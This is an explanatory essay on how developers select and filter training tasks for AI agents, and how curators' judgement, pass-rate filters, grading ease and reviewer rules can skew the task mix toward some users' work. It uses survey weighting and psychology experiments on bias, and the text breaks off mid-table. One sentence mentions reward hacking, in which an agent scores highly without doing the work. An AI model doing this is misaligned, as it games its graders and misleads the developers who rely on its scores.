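# How developers' judgement in filtering training tasks shapes whom AI agents serve

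## How tasks are chosen for training AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that takes many steps toward a user's goal, such as running commands, editing files or clicking through websites. Developers teach agents much of this through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The tasks come from people and, increasingly, from other models, and someone has to decide which ones to use. Those decisions could make an agent better at some users' work than at others'. No published study appears to trace one person's choices from a set of candidate tasks through to unequal service for users, so the case for this effect rests on separate pieces of evidence, some much firmer than others.

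### Learning from scored tasks

A task is an instruction to an agent, together with a way of scoring the result. The agent attempts the task in an environment, which is made up of software, files and permitted actions. A grader, which can be a test, program or model, scores the attempt. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people in this industry for a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI in early 2026, give a copy of Excel as an example of an environment. The task in their example is to build a pivot table of revenue by region from raw data, and the grader compares the table with a reference solution. The same copy of Excel might support hundreds of tasks.

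In the most common form of this training, the agent attempts the same task several times from the same starting point, and the algorithm compares the attempts. If a pass scores 1, a failure scores 0, and four of 16 attempts pass, the average score is 0.25. Each passing attempt gets a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and each failing attempt gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. Some versions rescale these weights. The update to the model makes the actions in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely. The technology company Xiaomi reports in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) that it used 1,568 tasks per update with 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 attempts in total.

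This procedure makes the agent better at whatever the graders reward on the tasks in the set, without reference to users, so the people who assemble the set matter. Curators are the people who write, select, edit or reject tasks. The candidate pool is all the tasks available before filtering. The target population is the users and kinds of work that the developer wants the agent to serve. The sampling frame is the list or record from which curators draw tasks, such as a set of public code repositories or a table of occupations.

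The pool of candidate tasks can leave out some users' needs even before developers filter it. Xiaomi collected real requests from its own employees to capture everyday programming. Real requests are a better source than invented ones, but employees of a large technology company don't represent the full range of people who ask an agent for code.

### A spreadsheet report, from idea to training set

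Suppose a curator wants agents to produce a monthly sales report with a workbook of transactions, a table by region, and a short note on what changed. The process described here combines several published accounts, and probably no single company follows it exactly.

Someone first has to judge whether a task is common or valuable enough to teach. Xiaomi surveys common professional tasks, then combines and generalises them into "seed tasks". The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model with a Korean office-work training set, describes a more systematic method. It uses a grid of 11 industries by 12 task types, with the mix of output formats set to match statistics from real work products in each sector. These statistics partly replace intuition, although a person still drew up the grid.

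Developers then need files for the tasks, and must judge whether those files are realistic. At Xiaomi, model agents generate the documents and databases, and a review agent checks that names, totals and dates agree. This consistency is easy to mistake for realism. In *I Don't Want Your Janky Harness / Environment bro*, Auriel W, a researcher who has worked on Google's Gemini models, lists clean mock data among the common faults of training environments, because real data has typos and missing fields. A sales workbook with every region spelled consistently would pass a consistency check but still look odd to many people who handle such workbooks.

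Developers have to decide how much a task's instruction may omit before it becomes underspecified, meaning that it lacks information needed to settle what counts as success. A manager might type "can you do the regional numbers for March?", while a curator might write a page covering columns, rounding and file names. The AI company Reflection varies the level of detail when it generates command-line tasks, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The least detailed instructions omit requirements that an agent could infer from context or common sense, and the most detailed spell out every part of the output, including edge cases.

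A task's fitness to grade depends on whether "a good report" can be turned into a score. Checking the totals is much easier than checking whether the note highlights the change a sales director would care about. The usual tool for the harder check is a rubric, a list of criteria that a person or model applies one by one. In *Your Rubric Was Written by Someone Who Has Never Done the Job*, Auriel complains that an engineer or contractor often "Googles a domain for an afternoon" and produces criteria about format and length. This is one practitioner's opinion, presented as such, but it describes a specific way that an outsider's idea of good work gets into the reward.

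Some teams have specialists review candidate tasks. *OfficeTown* (2026) is a benchmark for testing agents rather than training them, but it documents such a review in unusual detail. Seventy-one experts from eight professional domains reviewed office tasks for realism, clear objectives, sufficient inputs and feasibility, and checked whether the rubrics allowed for valid alternative solutions. The records cover 1,051 candidate tasks and 32,274 rubric criteria, and the experts recommended 3,842 changes to individual criteria. The final set has 406 tasks, 394 of them with expert feedback, though the tasks and rubrics were changed again after the review without further human checks.

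In the last step, agents try the task and someone reads what they did. In *You never spend time with your model and we can ALL tell*, Auriel tests the task at this stage by asking "Could I solve this task with the same context". If the answer is no, the environment is at fault and the task needs repair. If the task passes, it enters the training set, and someone also has to choose what proportion of the set it makes up.

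### Who makes tasks, and what buyers want

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment startups, newer laboratories and frontier laboratories, nine by call and nine in writing. Specialised startups make many of the tasks, as do older data companies such as Mercor and Surge, the laboratories' own teams, and software companies that build environments around their own products. Most interviewees who discussed price said a task costs $200 to $2,000, but that especially complex software work can cost $20,000. A replica of a website costs around $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned figures near $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product like Slack.

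The buyers most wanted protection against reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score without doing the work. They also wanted tasks of the right difficulty, and a range of difficulties. Demand was growing for office workflows such as expense reports, slides and customer records. Realism also came up, partly in complaints. One laboratory researcher said the market was full of buggy website copies that were no use to anyone.

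Interviewees said that knowledge of the field and skill at prompting matter more for writing good tasks than machine-learning expertise. One added "product sense", explaining, "You want to know how people are actually using these tools." Another thought that a very heavy user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, might be better than an AI researcher at finding the limits of current models.

That advice is plausible for finding hard tasks but weaker for finding representative ones, since a heavy user of a coding agent mostly knows how heavy users behave. Barber and Denain use interviews to show what the trade values, but they report no test of whether people with product sense choose tasks closer to ordinary use.

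### Intuition and four other filters

Some practitioners openly defend using intuition to choose training tasks. Auriel writes that reading enough attempts builds "an intuition that no metric can replace" about when data will produce learning and when it will produce noise. In a job notice for its *Research Engineer, Universes* role, which involves building "ultra-realistic settings" for training, Anthropic asks for "good research taste". But Auriel's intuition is mainly about whether a model will learn from a task. Thousands of hours with model transcripts may not help much in judging whether the task resembles the work of a payroll clerk or a school secretary.

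A lopsided training set is also weak evidence of lopsided intuition, because at least four other filters narrow the set.

Ease of automatic grading is probably the oldest criterion for choosing tasks. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) observe in *Scaling Environments for LLM Agents in the Era of Learning from Interaction* that progress in reinforcement learning has come largely from fields such as mathematics and programming, where a program can easily check an answer. Grading tasks in healthcare and policy-making requires expert judgement, or results that take a long time to arrive. A curator could think a task realistic and still drop it because nobody can score it.

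Filtering by the model's pass rate removes even more tasks. Under the method described above, the agent learns nothing from a task it always fails or always passes. If all 16 attempts fail, the average is 0 and every attempt gets a weight of 0 − 0 = 0, and if all 16 pass, every weight is 1 − 1 = 0. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's book on this kind of training, describes a run whose reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps because the model could not do the task at all.

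Between those extremes the signal varies. If the agent passes a task with probability $p$, the chance that $N$ attempts include at least one pass and at least one failure is

$$S_N(p) = 1 - p^N - (1-p)^N,$$

which, as *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) sets out, peaks at $p = 0.5$. With eight attempts, a task at 50% gives a mixed group 99% of the time and a task at 2% only 15% of the time. With 64 attempts the 2% task manages 73%. This is roughly where Barber and Denain's interviewees drew the line: several wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

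Filtering can remove most candidate tasks. The coding project in *LEGO-RL* (2026) started with 36,884 candidates. Static filtering, followed by checks that each task would run and could be graded reliably, left 21,681. Keeping only the tasks that the model solved one, two or three times in four attempts left 2,699, about 7% of the original pool. *Let It Flow* (2025), on the ROME model, reports cutting about 60,000 candidates to about 2,000, mainly by difficulty. A pass-rate filter ignores realism, but it still favours some users over others because it removes work that the current model cannot do at all, at least until the model improves enough for curators to bring it back.

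Cost also affects which tasks developers choose, since a developer on a budget will find it easiest to add tasks in areas where a model can both write and check them. The automated pipeline in *SCALECUA* (2026) produces computer-use tasks, many of them in office software, for about $1 per accepted task. In Sequoia Capital's talk *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor chief executive Brendan Foody put the cost of a task at $1,500 before any margin, based on ten hours of an expert's time at $150 an hour. These are different products, and the expert's task may well be harder and better.

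Commercial demand is the remaining filter. Foody said that customers want to reach the top of a particular leaderboard, and that Mercor sets a price and a number of tasks based on what this is worth to them. Whoever designed the leaderboard therefore helps choose the training tasks, perhaps without knowing it.

### Does one engineer decide?

The choice of training tasks sometimes rests partly with one person. Anthropic's job notice for a *Research Engineer, Environment Scaling* offers one person ownership of the whole process, from "identifying high-value tasks" to designing rewards, managing vendors and measuring the effect on the model, though that person also works with domain experts and product teams. The notice describes a role and doesn't record who rejected which task, so it can't settle how much one person decides in practice.

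Some frontier laboratories may buy too many training tasks for one developer to review them all. Foody said that certain laboratories might buy 50,000 tasks a month from Mercor. Auriel takes about 90 minutes to read ten attempts. At that rate, reading one attempt at each of the 50,000 tasks would take 7,500 hours, or a month of full-time work for about 47 people.

Models do much of the task review. Reflection put every command-line task through more than 15 quality checks by a model judge. For software tasks, one stage of review covered three criteria with three separate model calls each, and a single valid objection was enough to reject the task. If the judge objected wrongly on 5% of calls, and the errors were independent, a sound task would fail 37% of the time. Errors by one model are unlikely to be independent, so the true figure would be lower. In Reflection's account, human experts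 mostly checked the judge's work on command-line tasks. They measured how well it performed and identified verdicts that departed from the purpose of a check. Xiaomi also uses a review agent, which reads attempts at office tasks and rewrites criteria that are too strict or too lax.

An engineer is more likely to write a definition of a realistic request for a model to apply to every task than to accept or reject each task by feel. This may give one person's idea of a realistic request more influence, because the model will repeat any blind spot in the definition across the whole pool, whereas a panel of 71 experts would sometimes disagree. This is an inference, since companies seldom publish who wrote their definitions or how many people debated them.

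Developers publish a fair amount about their training tasks. Reflection lists the stages of its filtering and the size of its taxonomy for command-line work (182 subject domains and seven styles of instruction, among other labels), and Xiaomi has released some of its environments. But outsiders rarely see the rejected tasks, the reasons for rejection, or the contracts that told a vendor what to make. Barber and Denain report that laboratories bring task-making in-house partly to keep their training priorities confidential, and that vendors often don't know how customers use what they buy. SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems for testing models, is a rare case where the filtering decisions are public.

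### The comparison with surveys

Survey and test designers have a similar problem. They choose a few dozen questions to represent a whole domain, such as numeracy or health, and draw respondents from a list meant to represent a population. If the questions cover only part of the domain, or the list leaves people out, the results are misleading. Tasks in a training set likewise represent kinds of work, so decades of experiments on choosing and reviewing questions are relevant to curators of agent tasks.

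Unlike a questionnaire item, which measures a person and leaves them more or less as before, a training task changes the agent. An analyst who finds too many survey questions on one topic can reweight the answers, but reweighting an agent's test scores after training does not help users whose work was missing from the training set.

Training can also reduce the effect of a gap in the task set, because skills transfer between tasks. Foody reported that training an open model, GLM 4.7, on 1,800 professional tasks raised its corporate law score from 4.7% to 26.6%, using about $500,000 of computing. The gains reportedly carried over to other tests, including GDPval, a benchmark of professional work. Foody sells such tasks and gave no breakdown by type of user. People whose work is scarce in the training set may lose little if transfer is as broad as this result suggests, but they could lose a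 great deal if it is narrow.

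## How a filter changes the mix of tasks

A curator who rejects some kinds of task more often than others changes the mix of tasks an agent practises, even when each decision looks sensible by itself. Simple arithmetic gives the size of the change.

Let $p(x)$ be the share of type $x$ in the candidate pool, and let $r(x)$ be its retention rate, the share of those tasks that the curator keeps. Across the whole pool the curator keeps a proportion $E[r] = \sum_x p(x)\,r(x)$, so the share of type $x$ in the kept set is

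$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\,r(x)}{E[r]}.$$

Suppose a pool has 1,000 tasks, 600 from programmers and 400 from clerks. If the curator keeps 80% of the programmers' tasks and 30% of the clerks', 480 and 120 remain, and the clerks' share falls from 40% to 20%. A much stricter curator who kept 8% and 3% would end up with the same mix, because the filter's effect on the mix depends only on the ratio between the two rates.

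The effects of successive filters compound. Suppose the developer next drops every task that a program can't score, which removes 10% of the surviving programmers' tasks and 40% of the surviving clerks' tasks. That leaves 432 programmers' tasks and 72 clerks' tasks, so the clerks' share is now 14%.

The same reasoning gives the error in any average taken over the kept tasks. Let $y(x)$ be some property of type $x$, such as the length of its instructions or an agent's success rate. The average over the kept set minus the average over the pool is

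$$\sum_x q(x)\,y(x) - E[y] = \frac{E[ry]}{E[r]} - E[y] = \frac{E[ry] - E[r]E[y]}{E[r]} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r,y)}{E[r]}.$$

Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of the programmers' tasks and 50% of the clerks'. Its average is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68 over the pool and 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74 over the kept set. The average rises by 0.06 even though the agent's success rate on each group's tasks is unchanged. In the formula, $E[ry]$ is 0.444, the covariance is 0.444 − 0.6 × 0.68 = 0.036, and dividing by 0.6 gives the same difference.

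*Using response probabilities for assessing representativity* (Bethlehem, 2012) derives this expression for surveys, where $r$ is each person's probability of responding. The bias is zero if everyone has the same $r$ or if $r$ is unrelated to $y$. It can't exceed $S_y\sqrt{1/E[r] - 1}$, where $S_y$ is the standard deviation of $y$ across the pool. In the example this limit is 0.12, which a curator would reach by keeping every programmer's task and no clerk's.

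The maximum possible bias rises as the filter gets stricter. It is 0.8 standard deviations at the example's 60% retention, and 3.6 at 7%, which is roughly what the LEGO-RL coding project kept. The actual bias may be smaller, and a filter that removed 93% of every kind of work would cause none.

### Weighting the mix back

Survey statisticians typically correct for unequal chances of inclusion by starting with a weight for each sampled unit equal to the inverse of its chance of inclusion. Haziza and Beaumont call this the design or basic weight in *Construction of Weights in Surveys*. Here, each programmer's task that passes the filter gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and each clerk's task that passes gets 1/0.3 = 3.33. The weighted totals are 600 for programmers and 400 for clerks, as in the pool. In training, a developer could get the same effect by using each clerk's task about 2.7 times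 as often as each programmer's.

Weighting costs precision, because a few heavily weighted tasks now have a large influence on the result. The usual measure is an effective sample size due to the statistician Leslie Kish:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{480 \times 1.25^2 + 120 \times 3.33^2} \approx 480.$$

*balance* (2023), which describes a software package for correcting biased samples, explains this quantity as the approximate number of independent observations that would give the same variance. So the 600 weighted tasks give about the same variance as 480 independent ones. It is a coincidence that there are also 480 programmers' tasks.

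Kish's formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the property of interest. Spencer (2000) points out in *An Approximate Design Effect for Unequal Weighting* that an unweighted estimate would do as well or better in that case. In the example, the weights are clearly related to success, though a direct calculation with pass-or-fail scores also happens to give 480. The formula also measures only the variance that weighting adds. Little and Vartivarian note in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?* that it leaves out the reduction in bias, which is the main reason to weight.

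*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) uses a measure by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng that combines bias and variance. It is the size of the simple random sample whose average would have the same expected squared error as the average of the data being assessed. With pass-or-fail scores, the 600 unweighted tasks have a squared bias of 0.0036 and a sampling variance of about 0.0003, which makes them equivalent to a random sample of 56 tasks. Keeping 60,000 tasks with the same skewed filter would raise that figure only to about 60, whereas weighting the original 600 raises it to 480.

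Election results can test this point. *Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?* (Bethlehem, 2009) compares forecasts of the 2006 Dutch parliamentary election. Three polls drew 1,000 to 2,500 people from web panels and weighted the answers, and they missed the parties' seat counts by an average of 1.27 to 2.00 seats. A survey of 2,600 people drawn at random from the population register missed by an average of 0.36. That survey also interviewed people face to face over several weeks, so selection may not explain the whole gap. The result of a web vote for a Dutch book prize is hard to explain without selection. More than 90,000 people voted, and 72% chose a new Bible translation after a campaign by Bible societies and Christian media.

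The weighted polls were still wrong, and the conditions for weighting are at least as hard to meet with tasks. A developer has to know $r(x)$, which means keeping a record of the rejected tasks and their types. The curator also has to choose more or less at random within each type. Suppose the 400 clerks' tasks consist of 100 tidy requests for spreadsheet formulas and 300 messier requests about emails and forms. A curator with a programmer's tastes keeps 90 of the formula requests and 30 of the others, which is still 30% overall. Multiplying all 120 by 3.33 restores the clerks' total to 400, but that total now represents 300 formula requests and 100 messier ones, the reverse of the original mix.

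Weighting also can't bring back a type with $r = 0$, because there is no task to weight and 1/0 is undefined. Bethlehem explains that the classical theory of unbiased estimation therefore requires every member of the population to have a known, nonzero chance of selection. Web surveys broke this rule by excluding people without internet access. In 2007, 46% of households in the European Union had no access. The resulting bias in an estimated average equals the missing group's share of the population times the difference between the covered and missing groups' averages. Bethlehem adds that as coverage improves, the people still missing may become increasingly unlike everyone else, so the bias can persist. The same could happen with agent tasks if the last kinds of work to enter the pool are also the least familiar to the people building it.

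These corrections restore the mix of tasks in the candidate pool, which may differ from the target population. If clerks are 60% of the people the developer wants to serve, the pool already had too few of their tasks. Clerks' share of the kept set is then 40 percentage points too low, and correcting it takes weights of 3 for clerks' tasks and 0.5 for programmers'. With those weights, the 600 tasks have an effective sample size of only 300.

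*Survey-aware Machine Learning* (Oh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of weighting used to train a model rather than to calculate an average. It uses a US health survey that deliberately over-samples older adults and minority groups. Oh and colleagues trained two models to predict diabetes, one with survey weights and one without, and scored each on the chance that it ranks a person with diabetes above a person without it. Both models scored 0.782 on the raw sample. On data weighted to match the US population, the model trained with weights scored 0.830 and the other scored 0.809. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference may be noise, and the paper doesn't present it as proof that weighted training works better. But a developer who tested both models only on the raw sample would have had no reason to look for a difference.

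### Adding reviewers

Adding more reviewers helps with individual reviewers' quirks, since one person's lapses are unlikely to coincide with another's. It doesn't help with a bias that the reviewers share, and under some voting rules it makes that bias worse.

Suppose every task in the pool is sound, but each reviewer wrongly flags 10% of programmers' tasks and 30% of clerks' tasks because the clerks' requests look unfamiliar. If three reviewers judge independently and any of them can veto a task, 0.9³ = 73% of programmers' tasks survive and 0.7³ = 34% of clerks' tasks do. With a majority vote, a task is rejected only if at least two reviewers flag it. For a flag rate $f$, the probability of rejection is $3f^2(1-f) + f^3$, which is 2.8% for programmers' tasks and 21.6% for clerks' tasks. The table starts from the same pool, in which 40% of the tasks are clerks' tasks.

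| Rule for rejecting a task | Programmers' tasks kept | Clerks' tasks kept | Clerks' share of kept set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 90% | 70% | 34% |
| Any of three can veto | 73% | 34% | 24% |
| Two of three must object | 97% | 78% | 35% |
| All three must object | 99.9% | 97% | 39% |

The veto turns a moderate shared bias into a large one, but developers still have a good reason to use it because it catches more broken tasks. If each reviewer spots a real fault 60% of the time, three reviewers with a veto catch 94% of faulty tasks, compared with 65% under a majority vote. A broken task can teach an agent something false, so many teams will reasonably prefer to lose some sound tasks, even though some kinds of task are lost more often than others.

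Majority voting reduces a bias against unfamiliar tasks only if each reviewer flags those tasks less than half the time. If each reviewer flags 60% of the clerks' tasks, one reviewer would keep 40% of them, three reviewers voting by majority would keep 35%, and a very large panel would keep almost none.

Real reviewers are not fully independent even within one type of task. If all three always agreed, the veto would give the same result as a single reviewer, so the true figure lies between the first two rows of the table. Reflection's three model calls probably agree more often than three people would, so the bias compounds less, but the extra calls also add little. The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified used three human reviewers per problem, and their votes could be used to check these figures.

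### Relevant tasks in an unrepresentative set

In educational testing, an arithmetic test has content validity if its questions are a proper sample of the arithmetic the testers care about. Testers establish this by defining the whole domain and then sampling from it systematically. Item selection bias occurs when the sampling fails and the chosen questions differ from the domain in some consistent way.

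*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) helps explain the effects of filtering by describing two flaws in tests. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test leaves out important parts of the construct, which is the thing testers want to measure, such as mathematical knowledge. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when scores also depend on something else. For example, difficult prose in a science test gives poor readers lower marks than their knowledge of science deserves, while extraneous clues let some people succeed without the skill being tested.

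Both faults have close counterparts in agent tasks. A task set meant to cover office work underrepresents it if most of the tasks are spreadsheet formulas. A page of instructions that spells out every column name may supply clues that no manager would type, so an agent can do well without learning to work out what the manager wants. Messick warns that realistic simulations are especially prone to this, because contextual details can make a complicated problem manageable.

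Messick separates relevance from representativeness. Curators usually filter tasks by reading them one at a time, which lets them judge whether each task is relevant, meaning that somebody might really ask for it. But representativeness is a property of the whole set. In the example, all 480 programmers' tasks could be realistic, useful and well graded, and a reviewer could approve every one without noticing that the clerks' share had halved. Even a reviewer with better judgement about individual tasks would have to count each group's tasks to notice this.

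Deciding what to count is partly a matter of values. Messick suggests choosing tasks by their functional importance, but this could mean what people in a job do or what distinguishes an expert from a novice, and these usually point to different tasks. A clerk may spend most of the week renaming files and chasing missing invoices, while the hardest part of the job is spotting a fraudulent one. A developer who wants to extend the limits of a model will choose the fraud task, while one who wants to serve clerks may want many more tasks about routine invoices. The conflict is greater when tasks are expensive. Messick notes that long performance tasks give depth but reduce breadth, and an agent's training tasks are certainly long performance tasks.

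### Why curators might favour their own work

A curator might keep 80% of one group's tasks and 30% of the clerks' because the clerks' tasks are worse, with missing files or no clear way to score them. Psychologists have also found habits of judgement that could make a curator's $r(x)$ higher for tasks that resemble the curator's own work.

The false consensus effect is the tendency of people who make a choice to think it more common than people who chose otherwise do. In *The "False Consensus Effect"*, Ross, Greene and House (1977) asked 80 Stanford undergraduates to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Students could refuse without penalty. Afterwards they estimated how many of their peers would agree. Those who had agreed estimated 62% on average, and those who had refused estimated 33%. In fact 60% agreed, so the refusers made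 nearly all of the error.

Ross and colleagues propose several mechanisms, two of which fit curators well. People mostly know others like themselves, so the examples that come to mind are a biased sample. People also fill in the missing details of an ambiguous situation, and then assume that others face the situation they imagined. An engineer who reads "can you do the regional numbers for March?" might picture a database and a script, find the request too vague for either, and conclude that nobody would ask for it that way. A clerk might instead picture the spreadsheet the office opens every month.

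The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that the effect needn't be an error, because one's own choice is evidence about what other people would choose. Someone who starts with no idea how many students would wear the sign, and treats every percentage as equally likely, should estimate two-thirds after learning that one person agreed, or one-third after learning that one person refused. These are almost exactly the figures from the sandwich-board study. But students also know other things about their peers, so they should probably have given their own choice less weight.

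Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, tried to isolate the irrational part of people's tendency to project their own views onto others. They had 122 undergraduates agree or disagree with 40 statements from a personality test, then estimate how many adults would agree with each. Students who projected only as much as the evidence justified would not systematically overestimate support for the statements they endorsed. These students did, though the effect was modest, with an average correlation of 0.16 between endorsing a statement and overestimating its support. Warning students about the bias did not reduce it significantly, and neither did showing them the correct figure after each estimate, or doing both.

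Researchers have reliably found false consensus since then. *False Consensus Effect*, by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, cites a 1985 meta-analysis of 115 tests that found a moderate effect, and a 2024 study in which lobbyists and journalists projected their own views onto the public. The 2024 result is more worrying for curators, because knowing what the public thinks is part of a lobbyist's or journalist's job.

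There are two reasons not to apply these results directly to task selection. Ross and colleagues also asked students about 34 of their own traits, habits and expectations, and found no significant effect on the questions about everyday activities such as watching television or playing tennis, which are arguably the closest match to "how often do people ask for this?" Krueger and Clement report an earlier experiment in which people projected onto the general population and onto their own gender, but not onto the other gender. A programmer who thinks of clerks as a different sort of person may therefore not project onto them at all. The risk of projection is probably greater when the guidelines refer to what "a user" would want, because it is easy to picture a user much like oneself.

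Expertise creates a separate problem, known as the curse of knowledge: people who know something find it hard to predict the judgement of people who don't. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, gave 51 business students reports on eight companies and asked them to predict each company's 1980 earnings. Other students saw the same reports with the actual earnings filled in, and had to guess the first group's average prediction. The ideal strategy was to ignore the extra information. Camerer and colleagues measured how far people failed to do so with a weight $w$:

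$$\text{guess} = w \times \text{actual earnings} + (1-w) \times \text{uninformed prediction}.$$

A person free of the curse would have $w = 0$. The informed students' guesses leaned toward the actual earnings, even though the students earned a dollar for each guess within 10% of the right answer. Telling them the right answer after every guess made no clear difference. The bias fell by about half when students traded assets whose value depended on the uninformed predictions.

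A curator who has read the reference solution is in a similar position to the informed students. The instruction will look clearer than it is because the curator can't help filling the gaps, whereas in an unfamiliar field he or she will still notice them. The curator could therefore keep a request from his or her own trade and reject an equally underspecified one from another field as too vague. This would unintentionally raise $r$ for familiar work, though none of these experiments measured decisions about tasks.

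Researchers who study design use the term "I-methodology" for designers taking themselves as the typical user. Designers can do this without misjudging other users, since a designer in a hurry may never ask who else will use the product. The habit is easy to fall into when training agents. Auriel's test of whether "I" could solve a task with the same context is a sensible check for missing information, but a software engineer and a payroll clerk would let different tasks through. Engineers who build coding agents are also users of them, which makes the habit harder to notice when the same team moves on to agents for office work.

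### How much practice transfers

The selection model gives the mix of tasks but not the effect on users, which also depends on how far skills transfer. As a rough extension, suppose a clerk's task improves service to clerks by one unit and a programmer's task improves it by $t$ units, where $t$ is between 0 and 1. The average task then improves service to clerks by $0.4 + 0.6t$ with the pool's mix and by $0.2 + 0.8t$ with the filtered mix. If nothing transfers, the filter halves the clerks' gain. If half transfers, the gain falls from 0.7 to 0.6, a loss of 14%, and at $t = 0.9$ the loss is about 2%.

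Experiments that vary the training tasks can estimate $t$, which surely differs from skill to skill. Learning to check a file before overwriting it should help everyone, while learning the conventions of a Python test suite may do little for someone reconciling invoices. The extension also assumes that an agent learns as much from the 200th clerical task as from the first. If returns diminish quickly, 120 clerical tasks could provide most of the benefit of 240, and the filter would mostly harm the kinds of work for which the curator kept two or three tasks, or none.

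## Experiments on choosing representative items by judgement

A curator who knows about false consensus and the curse of knowledge might try to correct for them by choosing tasks that together resemble the target population's work. Statisticians and psychologists have tried this with census districts and quiz questions, where they could check the chosen set against the whole. Agricultural researchers already treated the person choosing a sample as a source of error in the 1930s, in *Observer's bias in sampling-observations on wheat* (Yates and Watson, 1934) and *Some examples of biased sampling* (Yates, 1935).

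### Twenty-nine Italian districts

In 1926 the original sheets of Italy's 1921 census were due for destruction. The Italian statisticians Gini and Galvani wanted to keep about 15% of them as a sample that would represent the whole country, whatever later researchers chose to study. They picked 29 of Italy's 214 districts. They calculated that a random draw of 29 had only about an 8% chance of getting average income as close to the national figure as they wanted, so they used purposive selection, which means choosing units deliberately so that the sample resembles the population. They looked for districts whose combined averages matched Italy's on seven known figures, or "controls", including the birth rate.

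The statistician Jerzy Neyman reports the results in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934). The averages of the seven controls matched well, but the averages of other characteristics often matched poorly. The distributions matched even less well, including those of the seven controls. Gini and Galvani were dissatisfied with their sample.

The method relies on a straight-line relationship. Let $y$ be a control, such as the birth rate, and $x$ a characteristic that someone may want to study later, such as income. If districts follow the line $x = a + by$ on average, then the average of $x$ in any sample will be about $a + b\bar{y}$, and a sample with the right $\bar{y}$ will also have about the right $\bar{x}$. If the relationship bends, a sample with the right $\bar{y}$ can still have the wrong $\bar{x}$. Neyman plotted income against the birth rate for all the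 Italian districts, and the line was far from straight.

He also built a toy population of nine districts in three groups of six people, with the control at −1, 0 and +1. In the first version, the groups' averages for $x$ lie on a straight line at −9, 0 and 9. In the last version, the middle group's average is also 9, which raises the population average from 0 to 3. One possible sample takes two people from the low group, three from the middle and two from the high group. Its control average is exactly right in both versions, but its error in $x$ is −0.14 in the first and 2.00 in the last. The sample has too many people from the middle group (43% instead of 33%), and nobody could tell this from the control average. Estimating each group separately and combining the estimates in the groups' true proportions gives an error of −0.08 in both versions.

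The same thing can easily happen with tasks. Suppose a third of the requests in a pool are 50 words long, a third are 200 words and a third are 350 words, for an average of 200. A curator who keeps only the 200-word requests matches the average but throws out every terse request.

Preferring typical items has a similar effect. In a Bulgarian farm survey that Neyman discusses, investigators divided about 5,000 villages into 28 groups and sampled 2% of the villages in each, but favoured villages whose mix of farms resembled the group's. Neyman objected that differences between villages are also a feature of the population, and that this procedure would bias estimates of them. A curator who favours requests that seem typical of clerical work risks making that work look more uniform than it is.

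Neyman also objected to the size of the units. The Italian districts had between 30,000 and about a million people each, and he compared choosing 29 of them to staking £100 on a single even bet. Someone who splits the £100 into a hundred bets can be fairly sure of winning or losing no more than £15 or £20. He preferred sampling 3,000 small units to sampling 30 large ones. He noted that choosing districts had largely determined the method, since Gini and Galvani thought Italy's smaller units, its 8,354 communes, were too many for purposive selection. For a survey of Polish workers he recommended a random draw within 113 strata, or groups, and the survey sampled 1,621 of 123,383 small areas. He could then calculate a limit on the likely error without knowing the true answer, which is impossible with a purposive sample unless its assumptions hold.

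A vendor's training set of 3,000 tasks built around the files of 30 companies is in some ways closer to a sample of 30 large districts than to 3,000 separate draws, because tasks from the same company share software, habits and probably task writers.

Gini and Galvani were more disciplined than a curator who works by feel, since they wrote down what they were matching, and they had complete figures for the country. Their sample was still unrepresentative on whatever they hadn't matched. But it had to serve almost any later study, whereas a developer may care about only a few features of a task set, and skills learned from the included tasks may transfer to some of the missing ones.

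### Quiz questions and overconfidence

Psychologists came across a similar problem by accident. From the 1970s, many of them studied overconfidence by asking people two-choice general-knowledge questions and then asking how sure they were of each answer, from 50% (a guess) to 100%. Average confidence was usually higher than the share of correct answers. Researchers took this as a flaw in human judgement, although the experimenters had usually chosen the questions themselves.

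Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, argued that much of people's apparent overconfidence on quizzes came from the choice of questions. Most people learn rules of thumb that work well in everyday life, such as that a city with colder winters lies further north. A question-setter is more likely to ask whether New York or Rome is further north, because nearly everyone gets it wrong (Rome is, despite its milder winters), than to ask about Berlin and Rome, where the rule works. People's confidence reflects how often the rule works in general, but the quiz contains too many exceptions.

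To test this, they gave 80 students at the University of Konstanz two sets of questions. The first had 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether the zip was invented before or after 1920. The second asked which of two cities was larger, for all 300 possible pairs of 25 cities drawn at random from the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. The students were overconfident by 13.8 percentage points on the chosen general-knowledge questions and underconfident by 0.9 points on the questions about randomly drawn cities.

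Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) later reviewed the accumulated studies in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*. They compared 95 groups of participants who answered selected questions with 35 groups who answered questions drawn at random from a defined domain. One of the random-sample studies, an experiment that Juslin published in 1994, found a bias close to zero, like the Konstanz study. In the title of that paper, Juslin attributes overconfidence to "informal experimenter-guided selection of almanac items".

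| Study | Choice of questions | Average confidence | Correct answers | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
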